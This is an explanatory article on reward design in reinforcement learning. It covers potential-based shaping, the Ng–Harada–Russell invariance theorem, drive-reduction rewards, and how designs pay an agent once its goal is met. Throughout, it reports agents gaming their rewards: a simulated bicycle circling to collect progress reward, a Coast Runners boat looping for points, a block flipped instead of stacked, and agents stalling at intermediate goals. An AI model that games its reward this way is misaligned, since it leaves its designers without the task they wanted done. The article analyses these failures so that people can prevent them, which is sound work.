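# Reward design: paying an agent for progress or for being in a satisfied state

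## The ways to pay for a goal, and what each pays once the goal is met

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its state (a description of everything relevant to what happens next), chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. Training uses these rewards to change the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it receives more reward over time. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn.

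A designer can reward an agent with a goal in two obvious ways, for getting closer to the goal or for being there. An agent that reaches the goal and stays there keeps earning reward under the second scheme but earns nothing more under the first. The two schemes can still favour exactly the same behaviour when rewards are summed over enough steps, and some short algebra shows when this happens.

### A thirsty agent near water

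A simulated animal near a pond gradually loses water and regains it by drinking. Its setpoint, the value at which its body should hold a variable, is 100 units of water. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from the setpoint. With only one variable, the drive can be the gap itself, so an animal holding 90 units has a drive of 10, as does one that has drunk enough to hold 110. For a body with many variables, such as water, glucose and temperature, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, raise each gap to a power, add the results and take a root. The drive is then zero only when every variable is at its setpoint.

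Engineers more often work with a potential, Φ, which is a score for each state that is higher when the state is nearer the goal. The drive, D, falls as the goal gets nearer, so Φ = −D is a valid potential. For a robot with a job to do, a designer might prefer a score that runs from 0 (not started) to 1 (done). Whether the scale tops out at 0, as −D does, or at 1 matters only if the task can end.

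Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return ("expected" because where an action leads usually depends partly on chance). Many tasks also run in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a final state or runs out of time, and no more reward arrives after that.

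### Five designs

Write s for the state before a step and s' for the state after it.

The state reward is Φ(s'), the potential of the state the agent has just reached, and the agent receives it at every step. The plain difference reward is Φ(s') − Φ(s), the change in potential. When Φ is minus the drive, this is the drive-reduction reward. A drink that takes the animal from 90 units to 92 gives a reward of 2, and a dry spell that takes it back to 90 gives −2. Drinking is rewarded only when it reduces the drive, so the same drink taken at the setpoint of 100 moves the animal to 102 and gives −2. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) makes the same point about food eaten by an animal that is already full.

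The discounted difference reward multiplies the first term by γ, giving γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Designers usually add it to a task's own reward to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

One-sided progress reward rewards the agent for increases in potential but does not penalize it for decreases. Completion reward does not depend on the potential, and the agent receives it only when it finishes the task.

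The table lists the reward each design gives, on both scales, for one step in which the agent stays still in a satisfied state. In such a state, the agent has met the goal or its drive is zero.

| Design | Reward for a step from s to s' | One step at a goal with Φ = 1, γ = 0.99 | One step at a setpoint with Φ = −D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reward | Φ(s') | 1 | 0 |
| Plain difference | Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 0 | 0 |
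| Discounted difference | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | −0.01 | 0 |
| One-sided progress | the gain in Φ, or 0 if Φ fell | 0 | 0 |
| Completion reward | 1 on finishing, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the drive scale, even the state reward is zero at the setpoint, and it is negative for every step the agent spends away from it. In a task that never ends, using this scale doesn't change what the agent should do, because subtracting the same amount from every step's reward lowers every policy's return equally.

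The −0.01 also needs explaining. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the discounted difference in potential into the plain difference plus a leftover, (γ − 1)Φ(s'), which the agent receives whether or not it moves. The leftover is a small penalty where Φ is positive and a small bonus where Φ is negative. The bonus grows with distance from the goal, and an agent bumping into a wall receives it each time. In their grid-world task, an agent that stood at its starting distance for the full 324 steps would receive 3.24 from the leftover before discounting, against about 0.1 for an agent that walked to the goal in 20 steps. Adding 1 to the potential turns the bonus into a penalty. Once the episode reaches a final state, none of this changes the discounted return by more than a constant.

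### Adding up the steps

Let the agent start in s₀ and pass through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on without end, with γ below 1. Call its return under state reward S:

S = Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …

Call its return under plain difference P:

P = [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the second line every state after the first turns up twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it moves on. Φ(s₁) comes in with a weight of 1 and goes out a step later with a weight of γ, which leaves (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). Φ(s₂) comes in at γ and goes out at γ², which leaves γ(1 − γ)Φ(s₂). The same happens all the way along, and only the starting state has a departure with no arrival. So

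P = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)S.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training robot arms, goes through the same steps in an appendix. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so any policy that maximises S also maximises P. The identity holds for each sequence of states, so it also holds in expectation. Setting Φ = −D gives Keramati and Gutkin's well-known result that maximising discounted drive reduction is equivalent to minimising discounted drive.

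Discounting gives an agent a reason to stay at its setpoint, even though it earns zero reward per step there. The agent has already received a reward for arriving and would lose the same amount by leaving. The longer it waits to leave, the more that loss is discounted.

When γ = 1, that reason disappears. The potential added on arriving in a state is subtracted in full on leaving it, so over T steps the plain difference return is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), the final potential minus the initial one, whatever route the agent took. An animal that spent the afternoon comfortable and one that spent it close to death from thirst have the same return if they began and ended with the same amount of water.

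The discounted difference cancels in full at any γ. Its extra factor means that Φ(s₁) now comes in with a weight of γ, exactly the weight with which it goes out. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the intuition well: shaping adds a potential on one step and subtracts it again on the next. All that is left in an endless task is −Φ(s₀), the same number for every policy. So the discounted difference on its own gives an agent no reason to do anything in particular, and this is the very property that makes it safe to add to some other reward. (For the far end of the sum to vanish, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, γ has to be below 1 and the potential has to stay within bounds.)

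*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single steps around a loop can give large shaping rewards, but an agent cannot raise its discounted return by repeating the loop.

If the episode stops after T steps, the last state has an arrival and no departure, and both sums gain an end term. With S now standing for the state rewards up to the stop,

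plain difference return = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)S + γᵀΦ(s_T)

discounted difference return = −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T).

The second line shows that the discounted difference may not be neutral, because the agent's actions affect where the episode stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with two final states. One has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no true reward and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, the shaped agent does better by heading for the state with no true reward. Counting the potential as zero in whatever state the episode stops fixes this, because the shaping return is then −Φ(s₀) again for every policy. Grześ shows that this rule is also needed at γ = 1.

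### Lingering or finishing

Suppose a robot has almost finished a job. The potential Φ of its current state is 0.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot can stay in that state forever, or take one more step and finish the job, which raises Φ to 1. Finishing might leave it in the goal state, still receiving rewards, or it might end the episode.

| Return with γ = 0.99, from Φ = 0.9 | Linger | Finish, and the goal state goes on paying | Finish, and the episode ends |
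|---|---|---|---|
| State reward | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| Plain difference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Discounted difference, potential zero at the end | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In the top row, state reward totals 0.9 × 100 = 90 for lingering just short of the goal, 1 × 100 = 100 for finishing if rewards continue, and 1 for finishing if that ends the episode. Finishing therefore brings more reward if rewards continue. If finishing ends the episode, lingering brings ninety times as much, and a robot that has learned well under state reward will hover just short of the goal. Adding a completion reward of 1 doesn't fix this, because it raises the total for finishing only to 2.

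Plain difference favours finishing by 0.1 in both columns. When the episode ends, S is reduced to a single reward, but the end term γΦ(s₁) = 0.99 makes up for the rewards that stopped. This depends on using the real potential of the last state. Setting that potential to zero, as in the discounted difference, would make finishing worth −0.9 and lingering worth 0, so the reward would strongly favour lingering.

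The values in the bottom row are all equal, as they should be. With a completion reward of 1, finishing totals 0.1 and lingering totals −0.9. The difference of 1 comes entirely from the completion reward.

Tan and colleagues read more into the identity than this. They conclude that plain difference encourages a robot to reach a state of high progress and stagnate there instead of completing the task. For a finish that is certain to succeed, the table is against them. The goal state has the highest potential of all, so if rewards continue it is the best place to stagnate, and if they stop, the end term compensates. (Their own finite-episode formula contains that term. It disappears when they let the episode run for ever, which is not what an episode that stops at completion does.)

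Their worry is more justified when finishing is risky. If a failed attempt permanently lowers the potential to 0.5, the robot can gain 0.1 or lose 0.4, so under plain difference the attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. Completion reward alone would favour trying over lingering at any odds. If the robot can recover the lost potential ten steps later, the threshold falls to about 28%, because a penalty followed soon by an equal reward nearly cancels out. So plain difference can produce a robot that will not risk the last step, but only when failure is both likely and hard to undo.

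The results in the top row also depend on where the designer sets zero potential. If the designer subtracts 1 from every potential, the robot stands at −0.1 and the goal is at 0. Lingering then yields −10 in state reward and finishing yields 0, whether or not the episode ends there. The robot no longer gains by lingering, but penalizing every step creates an incentive to end the episode by any means. A thirsty animal with no water in reach, penalized for its drive at each step, gets its best return by ending the episode quickly, even by dying if death ends it. The shift doesn't affect plain difference, because the constant cancels within each step, provided the last state keeps its own potential.

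If rewards continue after the agent finishes, finishing is better than lingering by 10 under state reward but by only 0.1 under plain difference, which is smaller by the factor 1 − γ. This gap in size alone doesn't change which policy is best. But if the last step carries an effort penalty of 1, finishing is still better by 9 under state reward, while staying put becomes better under plain difference. The two designs have the same optimal policies only if nothing else enters the reward or the designer rescales one of them to match.

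The identity between returns does not describe how shaping affects learning during training. Under the zero rule, if the potential is negative everywhere short of the goal, the last step of any episode gives a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s), however badly the episode ended. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated this effect in a grid world with a strip of lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava halfway along the path gives about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. The shaping rewards sum to the same total over the whole episode either way, so lava is never the optimal choice. Early in training, though, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths. It did not make learning detectably faster than the task's own reward did, but a potential based on the shortest walkable path did.

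### Getting thirsty on purpose

The other test is whether an agent can get more reward by undoing its own success. Suppose the animal is at its setpoint, with a drive of 0. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it lets the drive rise to 10 in one step, as might happen after a very salty meal. Five steps later, a long drink brings the drive back to 0.

Under plain difference with γ = 1, the animal loses 10 when it gets thirsty and gains 10 when it drinks, for a net reward of 0. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid thirst, as long as it eventually drinks.

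One-sided progress gives the animal a reward of 10 for drinking but subtracts nothing when it gets thirsty. The animal can therefore collect 10 each time it gets thirsty and drinks, as many times as it likes. If it stays at its setpoint, as the designer presumably intended, it gets no reward.

With γ = 0.9, the plain difference gives the animal −10 at once and 10 × 0.9⁵, about 5.9, for the relief. The cycle nets about −4.1, so the animal does better to stay where it is. Staying is also better under state reward, though the scale is different. The animal spends five steps at Φ = −10, which discounts to about −41, and a tenth of that is −4.1, as the identity requires. The discounted difference gives −9 on the first step, 1 on each of the next four and 10 on the last, and the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly 0.

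Discounting does not fix the one-sided design. The agent still receives a discounted reward of 5.9 for drinking and no penalty for becoming thirsty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove more generally that, around any closed loop on which the potential varies, a one-sided bonus adds up to half the total movement of the potential, which is always more than zero. In their grid world, an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring squares, taking six actions a round to allow for the turns, can collect a discounted total of about 2.0, which is of the same order as the reward for reaching the goal. They ran 20 training runs with a bonus that was not potential-based, and the agent did not learn the task in any of them.

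### What decides whether the designs agree

In an endless task, state reward and plain difference share their optimal policies only if the discount factor γ is below 1, and plain difference gives a weaker incentive to stay satisfied as γ approaches 1. The five-step thirst lowers the return by 4.1 at γ = 0.9, by 0.49 at γ = 0.99, and by 0.05 at γ = 0.999. A small penalty for drinking, or a little noise in the animal's estimate of its own thirst, could easily swamp a difference of 0.05.

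How episodes end matters as much, especially when they are short. The end term has weight γᵀ, which at γ = 0.99 is about 0.82 after 20 steps and about 0.04 after 324. In a long episode that ends at a time limit, the designs behave nearly as they would in an endless task. In a short episode that the agent itself can end, the scale of the potential and the treatment of the final state can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

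The remaining condition is whether the agent is penalized for losses, and a partial penalty may not be enough. Without discounting, any penalty smaller than the full loss gives the agent a net gain from every cycle of thirst and relief. With γ = 0.9 and relief after five steps, the agent stops gaining from the cycle once the penalty reaches 59% of the loss. With γ = 0.99, the penalty has to reach 95%.

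## A simulated bicycle that was paid for approaching its goal

The best-known failure of one-sided progress reward comes from an experiment with a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent the task of keeping the bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place.

Randløv (1998) described the first half of the work, learning to balance, in a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At every time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, the angle of the handlebars and their turning speed. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight to one side. The only reward was a penalty for falling over, after which the bicycle started again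 from the same spot. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was seven metres. Across 40 agents, learning to stay up for 1,000 seconds took about 500 falls on average. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, reports 1,700 practice rides for what is apparently the same project, and adds that the bicycle still couldn't ride in a straight line.

The agent learned with an algorithm called Sarsa(λ), which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. This estimate is called the action value. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards r + γQ(s', a'), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state and action. Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action, and the λ refers to a fading record of recent choices. Because a twist of the handlebars may cause a fall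 many steps later, the algorithm also adjusts the values of recent actions, the older ones by less.

To teach the agent to ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which a trainer rewards an animal for small steps towards the desired behaviour. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

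Retellings often move the centre of the circle from the starting point to the goal. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on agents that follow written instructions, describes the bicycle as circling a goal. A bicycle on a circle centred on its goal would earn nothing for progress, because it never gets any closer. If the circle is centred on the starting point and the goal lies outside it, the distance to the goal rises and falls by the circle's diameter, 40 to 100 metres, on every lap. The bicycle is rewarded for the approach and not penalised for the equal retreat.

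The physics of bicycles probably contributed to the circling too. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that circles of a certain radius are very stable for a bicycle, so a novice rider is likely to find them by chance. The agent gained by repeating them because it was not penalized for riding away from the goal. The researchers later trained an agent that balanced and reached the goal.

### Four steps around a loop

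Suppose a bicycle is 100 metres from its goal. It can ride a loop of four steps, which take it to distances of 90, 100, 110 and 100 metres, or it can ride straight to the goal in ten steps of 10 metres. Reaching the goal ends the episode. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that a metre gained is worth one point, and let γ be 0.99.

| | One-sided progress | Plain difference | Discounted difference |
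|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m to 90 m | 10 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 90 m to 100 m | 0 | −10 | −9 |
| 100 m to 110 m | 0 | −10 | −8.9 |
| 110 m to 100 m | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Return from one lap | 19.7 | 0.002 | 3.94 |
| Return from circling for ever | 500 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Return from riding straight to the goal | 95.6 | 95.6 | 100 |

Under one-sided progress, circling earns about five times as much reward as riding directly to the goal, so the agent that circled had learned its task well, as the reward defined it. Adding a completion reward of 100 would raise the total for the direct ride only to about 187, and circling would still earn more.

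Penalizing the retreat is enough to stop the circling, as the plain difference column shows. But plain difference still gives the agent a strong incentive to ride to wherever the potential is highest. If the designer has put that peak in the wrong place, the agent can get 95.6 by going there, and a completion reward of 1 at the true destination is unlikely to outweigh that. Discounted difference totals 100 wherever the agent rides, so a completion reward of 1 is enough to determine where it goes.

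### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng and colleagues traced the bicycle's failure, and a similar one in a soccer-playing robot, to the form of the added reward. Their theorem concerns Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. For any task reward R and any potential Φ, if F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is added to the reward at every step, the policies that are optimal for R + F are exactly those that are optimal for R, whatever the environment. If F does not have this form, then in some environment, with some task reward R, an inferior policy is optimal for R + F.

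The proof that this form is safe takes only a few lines. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V\*(s) be the highest of these values in state s. With E for the average over chance, the values satisfy

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γV\*(s')].

Now add the shaping reward, and try the guess that every action value in state s drops by Φ(s). The best value in the next state would then be V\*(s') − Φ(s'). Putting this into the right-hand side, with the shaped reward in place of R, gives

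E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(V\*(s') − Φ(s'))] = E[R + γV\*(s')] − Φ(s) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The two γΦ(s') terms cancel, leaving the original guess. When γ is below 1 and the rewards and potentials are bounded, only one set of values can satisfy this equation, so the guess is correct. The shift depends only on the state, so it cannot change which action is best. If steering left at 100 metres has a value of 0.90 and steering right has a value of 0.87, the shaped values are 100.90 and 100.87.

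The same cancellation applies to any fixed policy, so a policy falls short of the best one by the same amount under the shaped reward as under the task's own reward. This is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

To see why no other form is safe everywhere, compare two routes from a state s₁ to a final state s₀, where the episode ends. One goes directly. The other passes through s₂. The direct route earns F(s₁, s₀) in shaping and the detour earns F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₀). If these are equal for every choice of s₁ and s₂, define Φ(s) as −F(s, s₀), with Φ(s₀) = 0. Rearranging gives F(s₁, s₂) = γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which is the discounted difference. So any other shaping reward must favour one route over the other somewhere. An environment in which the task's own reward favours the other route by a smaller amount will then mislead the agent. (If F gives different rewards for two actions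 that lead to the same place, the same trick works with the two actions as the routes.)

A reward for one-sided progress fails this test. From 10 metres away, going straight to the goal earns 10. Moving out to 20 metres and then going to the goal earns nothing on the first step and 20 on the second, or 19.8 after discounting. Even if the task's own reward favours the direct route by 5, the agent will take the detour.

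This half of the theorem applies to a designer who knows nothing about the environment. A designer who knows that the bicycle can only move forward doesn't need a penalty for retreat. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers known environments and characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Many more changes are allowed in this case. For instance, the designer can lower the value of a bad action as far as they like, because an optimal policy would never choose it anyway. But the designer has to know which actions are bad, and someone who knew that would have little need for shaping.

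### Episodes that end and potentials that change

An episode that stops leaves the last potential uncancelled, which is why Grześ's rule counts it as zero.

Mirchandani and colleagues cancel the bonuses differently. Their agent has a main instruction, such as putting a ball next to a key, and receives a small bonus, λ (unrelated to the λ in Sarsa), for each simpler instruction it completes on the way. It can receive each bonus only once per episode, a limit they introduced with the bicycle in mind. When the agent completes the main task, they subtract all its bonuses from the last reward, with each bonus scaled up to undo the discounting. If γ is 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at step 20 becomes a deduction of about 0.135 at step 50. Every successful episode then has the return it would have had without bonuses. The agent keeps its bonuses when it fails, so the method is safe only while the bonuses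 from a failure stay smaller than the return from a success.

A potential can also change during training, for example when a program learns its estimate of progress as it goes along. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantee survives if the designer records when the agent entered each state. With t as the time of arrival in s and t' as the time of arrival in s', the shaping reward becomes

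F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t).

Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the score subtracted when an agent leaves a state is the one that was added when it entered, even if the estimate has changed since. Suppose an agent enters a state with a score of 0.6 and the estimate then falls to 0.4. The agent loses 0.6 when it leaves. If the designer subtracts the current score instead, the agent loses only 0.4 and keeps an unearned 0.2. If the estimate tends to fall this way in some part of the environment, the agent can collect reward by going in circles there.

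### Shaping as a set of first guesses

A designer can also give an agent the information in a potential through its initial action values, without changing the reward. A learner like the bicycle's usually starts with these values at zero. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the discounted difference with one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to every action value. He proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning.

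The size of an update depends on the gap between r + γQ(s', a') and Q(s, a). For the shaped learner, the reward adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to that gap. For the other learner, the same amount comes from its initial values, which were higher by Φ(s') and Φ(s). If the learners have made the same updates so far, their next updates therefore match too. Their action values continue to differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing values within a state will choose the same way for both.

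This equivalence makes the theorem seem less surprising, because we expect a learner's first guesses to affect how long it takes to find the best policy, but not which policy is best. It also suggests why the zero rule for final states is natural, since a final state has no actions left to take and so no action value to raise. A potential that changes during training doesn't correspond to a choice of initial values, because a designer sets those only once.

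It also explains how adding a constant to the potential can affect learning. Adding 10 to every potential is the same as starting every action value 10 higher. Each action the agent tries then turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to untried actions and explores more. Subtracting 10 may instead make the agent keep repeating the first action it tries. If the values are stored in a table, a designer can set better starting values directly. This is hard with a neural network, because changing the output for one state changes it for others, so adding the shaping reward at each step is much easier.

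### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee is relative to the task's own reward, so shaping preserves any mistake in that reward. If the designer of the bicycle had treated one-sided progress as the task reward and then added the discounted difference correctly, circling would have a value of 600 instead of 500, and riding straight to the goal about 196 instead of 96, so the agent would still circle.

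The designer decides which part of a reward counts as "the task", and the choice is not always obvious. *Specification Gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) describes an agent that earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track in a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. Instead of finishing the race, the agent learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks. DeepMind treats the blocks as badly designed shaping, in which case a potential-based reward would have fixed the problem. But hitting the blocks also raises the game score. If the designer takes the score as the task reward, circling is the better policy, and potential-based shaping will not change that.

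The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time with potentials based on distances and subgoals. But a potential that steers the agent the wrong way also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and by Wiewiora's equivalence, using one is like starting the agent with bad guesses that it has to unlearn. The agent will unlearn them with enough training, but the extra deaths in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid came early in training.

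Even a sensible potential can produce negative shaping rewards for correct steps. In a task with 200 equal steps, a potential that rises from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a correct step from 0.900 to 0.905 earns 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004. Every correct step from roughly the halfway point onward earns a negative shaping reward. Standing still at 0.9 earns −0.009, so the correct step still ranks higher. But an agent that has tried only the correct step receives a penalty for it, and may need many attempts to learn that the alternatives are worse.

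In practice, designers often give up the guarantee. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write shaping rewards for agents in small grid worlds. The rewards did not have to be potential-based, and Wang and colleagues say explicitly that they carry no guarantee. In one common failure, which they call reward flooding, the agent collects shaping reward without finishing the task, as the bicycle agent did. On a small puzzle with a key and a door, agents with no shaping succeeded 99.8% of the time by the end of training. Agents trained with the language model's first attempt at a reward averaged 85.3% over ten runs, though the runs varied widely.

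The results were very different on a larger version of the puzzle. Agents with no shaping succeeded 2.3% of the time, because they rarely reached the goal by chance and so had almost nothing to learn from. After the language model revised its reward using data from short trial runs, success rose to 97.6%. The revisions required up to 1,500 training episodes on top of the usual 3,000. They may also account for less of the improvement than they appear to. When Wang and colleagues gave the language models the same advice about common failures for their first attempts, the advantage of revising varied with the task and the model, and none of the six comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

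## Agents that stop at an intermediate goal

The bicycle agent earned its reward by moving towards the goal. Ng and colleagues also reported a soccer-playing robot that learned to touch the ball over and over because its designers rewarded it for touching the ball. This looks like a sensible hint, since a team needs the ball to score.

DeepMind described an agent that was supposed to stack a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking.

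Both rewards were for something useful only as a means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how large such a reward must be to do harm. They built a three-state environment in which even a very small reward does harm.

### Three states and a long wait

At each step the agent chooses to move or to stay.

| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
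|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | reaches the intermediate state with a small probability ε, otherwise remains | remains |
| Intermediate state | −1 | reaches the goal state | remains |
| Goal state | M, a large number | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

In soccer terms, the common state is open play, the intermediate state is having the ball in front of the goal, and the goal state is scoring. After a goal, play restarts and it takes a long time to get another chance to score.

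Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values in their diagrams, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one in the goal state. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 per round of 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step (in general, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)). Staying in the common state averages 0, and staying in the intermediate state averages −1. No policy can do worse than −1, so they call an agent that ends up in the intermediate state severely misaligned.

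Suppose the designer rewards the intermediate state with x per step instead of −1 and leaves the other rewards alone. An agent that goes on to the goal is away from the intermediate state for 16 steps on average and earns 20 in that time. Staying for those 16 steps earns 16x, so staying is better once x exceeds 1.25, about 6% of the reward for the goal. The agent's best policy under the designer's reward is then to stop at the intermediate state for good, and its true average falls from 1.12 to −1.

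For other values, Marklund and colleagues derive a threshold for the misplaced reward, which is εM/(1 + ε) when the common state has a reward of 0. If the wait in the common state averages 1,000 steps, a misplaced reward of just over 0.1% of M is enough to make the agent stop at the intermediate goal. The goal's reward may be huge, but it is averaged over the whole time until the agent next receives it.

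The paper's example uses a misplaced reward of M/20, which makes the agent stop at the intermediate goal only if ε is below 1/19. At ε = 1/15, staying would average 1 and going on about 1.24, so the agent would go on. The paper does say that ε must be small, but the failure has a definite threshold, and an ordinary-looking environment can fall on either side of it.

### Mixing reward with value

The main theorem covers a more systematic mistake than one wrong number. The value of a state, V\*, is the total reward above the long-run average that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. The goal state gives a reward of 20 and then leads back to the common state, so its value is 20 minus the average reward of 1.12, or about 18.9. The intermediate state has the lowest reward of the three, −1,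 but it leads to the goal state. After subtracting the average reward for the extra step, its value is about 16.8, nearly as high as the goal state's.

Marklund and colleagues say that a designer's reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*,

where r is the true reward and β is above 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, an agent that maximises r̂ will stop at the intermediate state once M is large enough and ε small enough.

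The threshold for β is about 0.13 when M = 20 and ε = 1/15, and about 0.002 when M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000. For large, rare goals, it is close to ε + 1/M.

"Slight" here means small compared with the goal's reward of 20. At β = 0.13, the reward for the intermediate state rises from −1 to about 1.3, which has the wrong sign. A designer who looked at that state alone would see that a penalty had become a reward, but nobody looks at every state in a large environment.

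### Learning a reward from people's choices

Designers sometimes put value into a reward on purpose to speed up learning, but Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards that a program learns from people. In a common method, a person sees two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program then fits a reward function to many such choices, assuming that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the total rewards collected in the two stretches. If the totals are equal, each stretch has a 50% chance of being picked. If one total is higher by 2, that stretch has about an 88% chance.

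People look further ahead than this. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a grid with treasure in one corner and no reward anywhere else. One short path heads towards the treasure and another heads away, but neither reaches it. Both paths contain zero reward, so the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, but a person would choose the one towards the treasure. The program can fit that choice only by putting reward on the squares nearer the treasure.

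The theorem for this case assumes that people add the value of the last state to the rewards collected on the way. Suppose two stretches each take one step from the same state s₀, one to s₁ and the other to s₁'. A person compares r(s₀) + V\*(s₁) with r(s₀) + V\*(s₁'). The program models this choice as a comparison of r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) with r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁'). The s₀ terms cancel in both comparisons, so the best fit makes r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁') equal to V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₁'). With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so β = 1.

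In the three-state environment, an agent trained on this learned reward gets 16.8 per step for staying at the intermediate state and an average of about 2.1 for going on. Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent will stay whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 at ε = 1/15. Going to the goal is worthwhile only if M is above 1, so the agent stops at the intermediate state in almost every case where it should go on.

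Longer stretches contain more of the true rewards, so the program recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in this case too, though their theorem about learned rewards covers only single steps.

One possible repair is to change the model of how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 that the program learn a reward function and a value function together and add the value of the last state to each stretch's score. The program can then attribute a preference for approaching the treasure to value, without assigning reward to the squares along the way. This helps only as far as the program can distinguish reward from value, and a small error in separating them may bring the problem back.

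### The same bonus under other rules

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for the intermediate state to the true rewards, again with M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The table compares four versions.

| Version | Average reward for stopping at the intermediate state | Average reward for going on | True average of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus at every step | 2 | 1.29 | −1 |
| Bonus once per round, on arrival | −1 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
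| Difference in potential, with Φ = 3 at the intermediate state and 0 elsewhere | −1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Bonus at every step, but the agent must leave after one | not possible | 1.29 | 1.12 |

Only the first version traps the agent at the intermediate goal. If the agent stays there forever, a one-time bonus for arriving adds nothing to its long-run average reward, while the penalty of 1 per step continues to lower it.

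However, the agent must receive the bonus only once per round, and giving it on every arrival does not guarantee that. Imagine a fourth state with no reward, next to the intermediate one, where the agent can step out and come straight back. With a bonus of 3 per arrival, stepping back and forth averages 1, so going on is still better. With a bonus of 4, it averages 1.5, against 1.35 for going on, so the agent will step back and forth forever. The soccer robot could repeat its touches in the same way. Forcing the agent to leave the intermediate state after one step doesn't help if it can return quickly by another route.

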